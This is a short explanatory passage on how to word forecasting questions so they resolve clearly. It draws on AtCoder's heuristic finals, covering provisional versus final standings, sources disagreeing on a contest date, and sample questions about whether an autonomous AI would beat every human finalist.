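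A forecasting question should name the ranking that will settle it. At AtCoder's 2026 heuristic final, the standings during the contest were provisional, and AtCoder calculated the final ones afterwards by running each contestant's last valid program on new test cases. A question settled by the provisional standings at the end of the contest could have resolved differently.

Sources can disagree even about the date of a contest. The University of Warsaw, where the winner studied, dates the 2025 final to 16 July, while Sakana AI dates it to August. A forecasting question with a 31 July deadline would have resolved differently depending on which source the judge read.

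A good question about the 2026 final might have been "Will an AI that works without human help during the contest finish above every human finalist in the heuristic division, according to AtCoder's final standings?" It would resolve as void if no AI took part. A second question could have been how many finalists would beat the best AI, with a probability for each number from zero to 12. A forecaster who expected a close contest and one who expected an easy AI win might both have answered 75% to the first question, but they would have answered the second differently.
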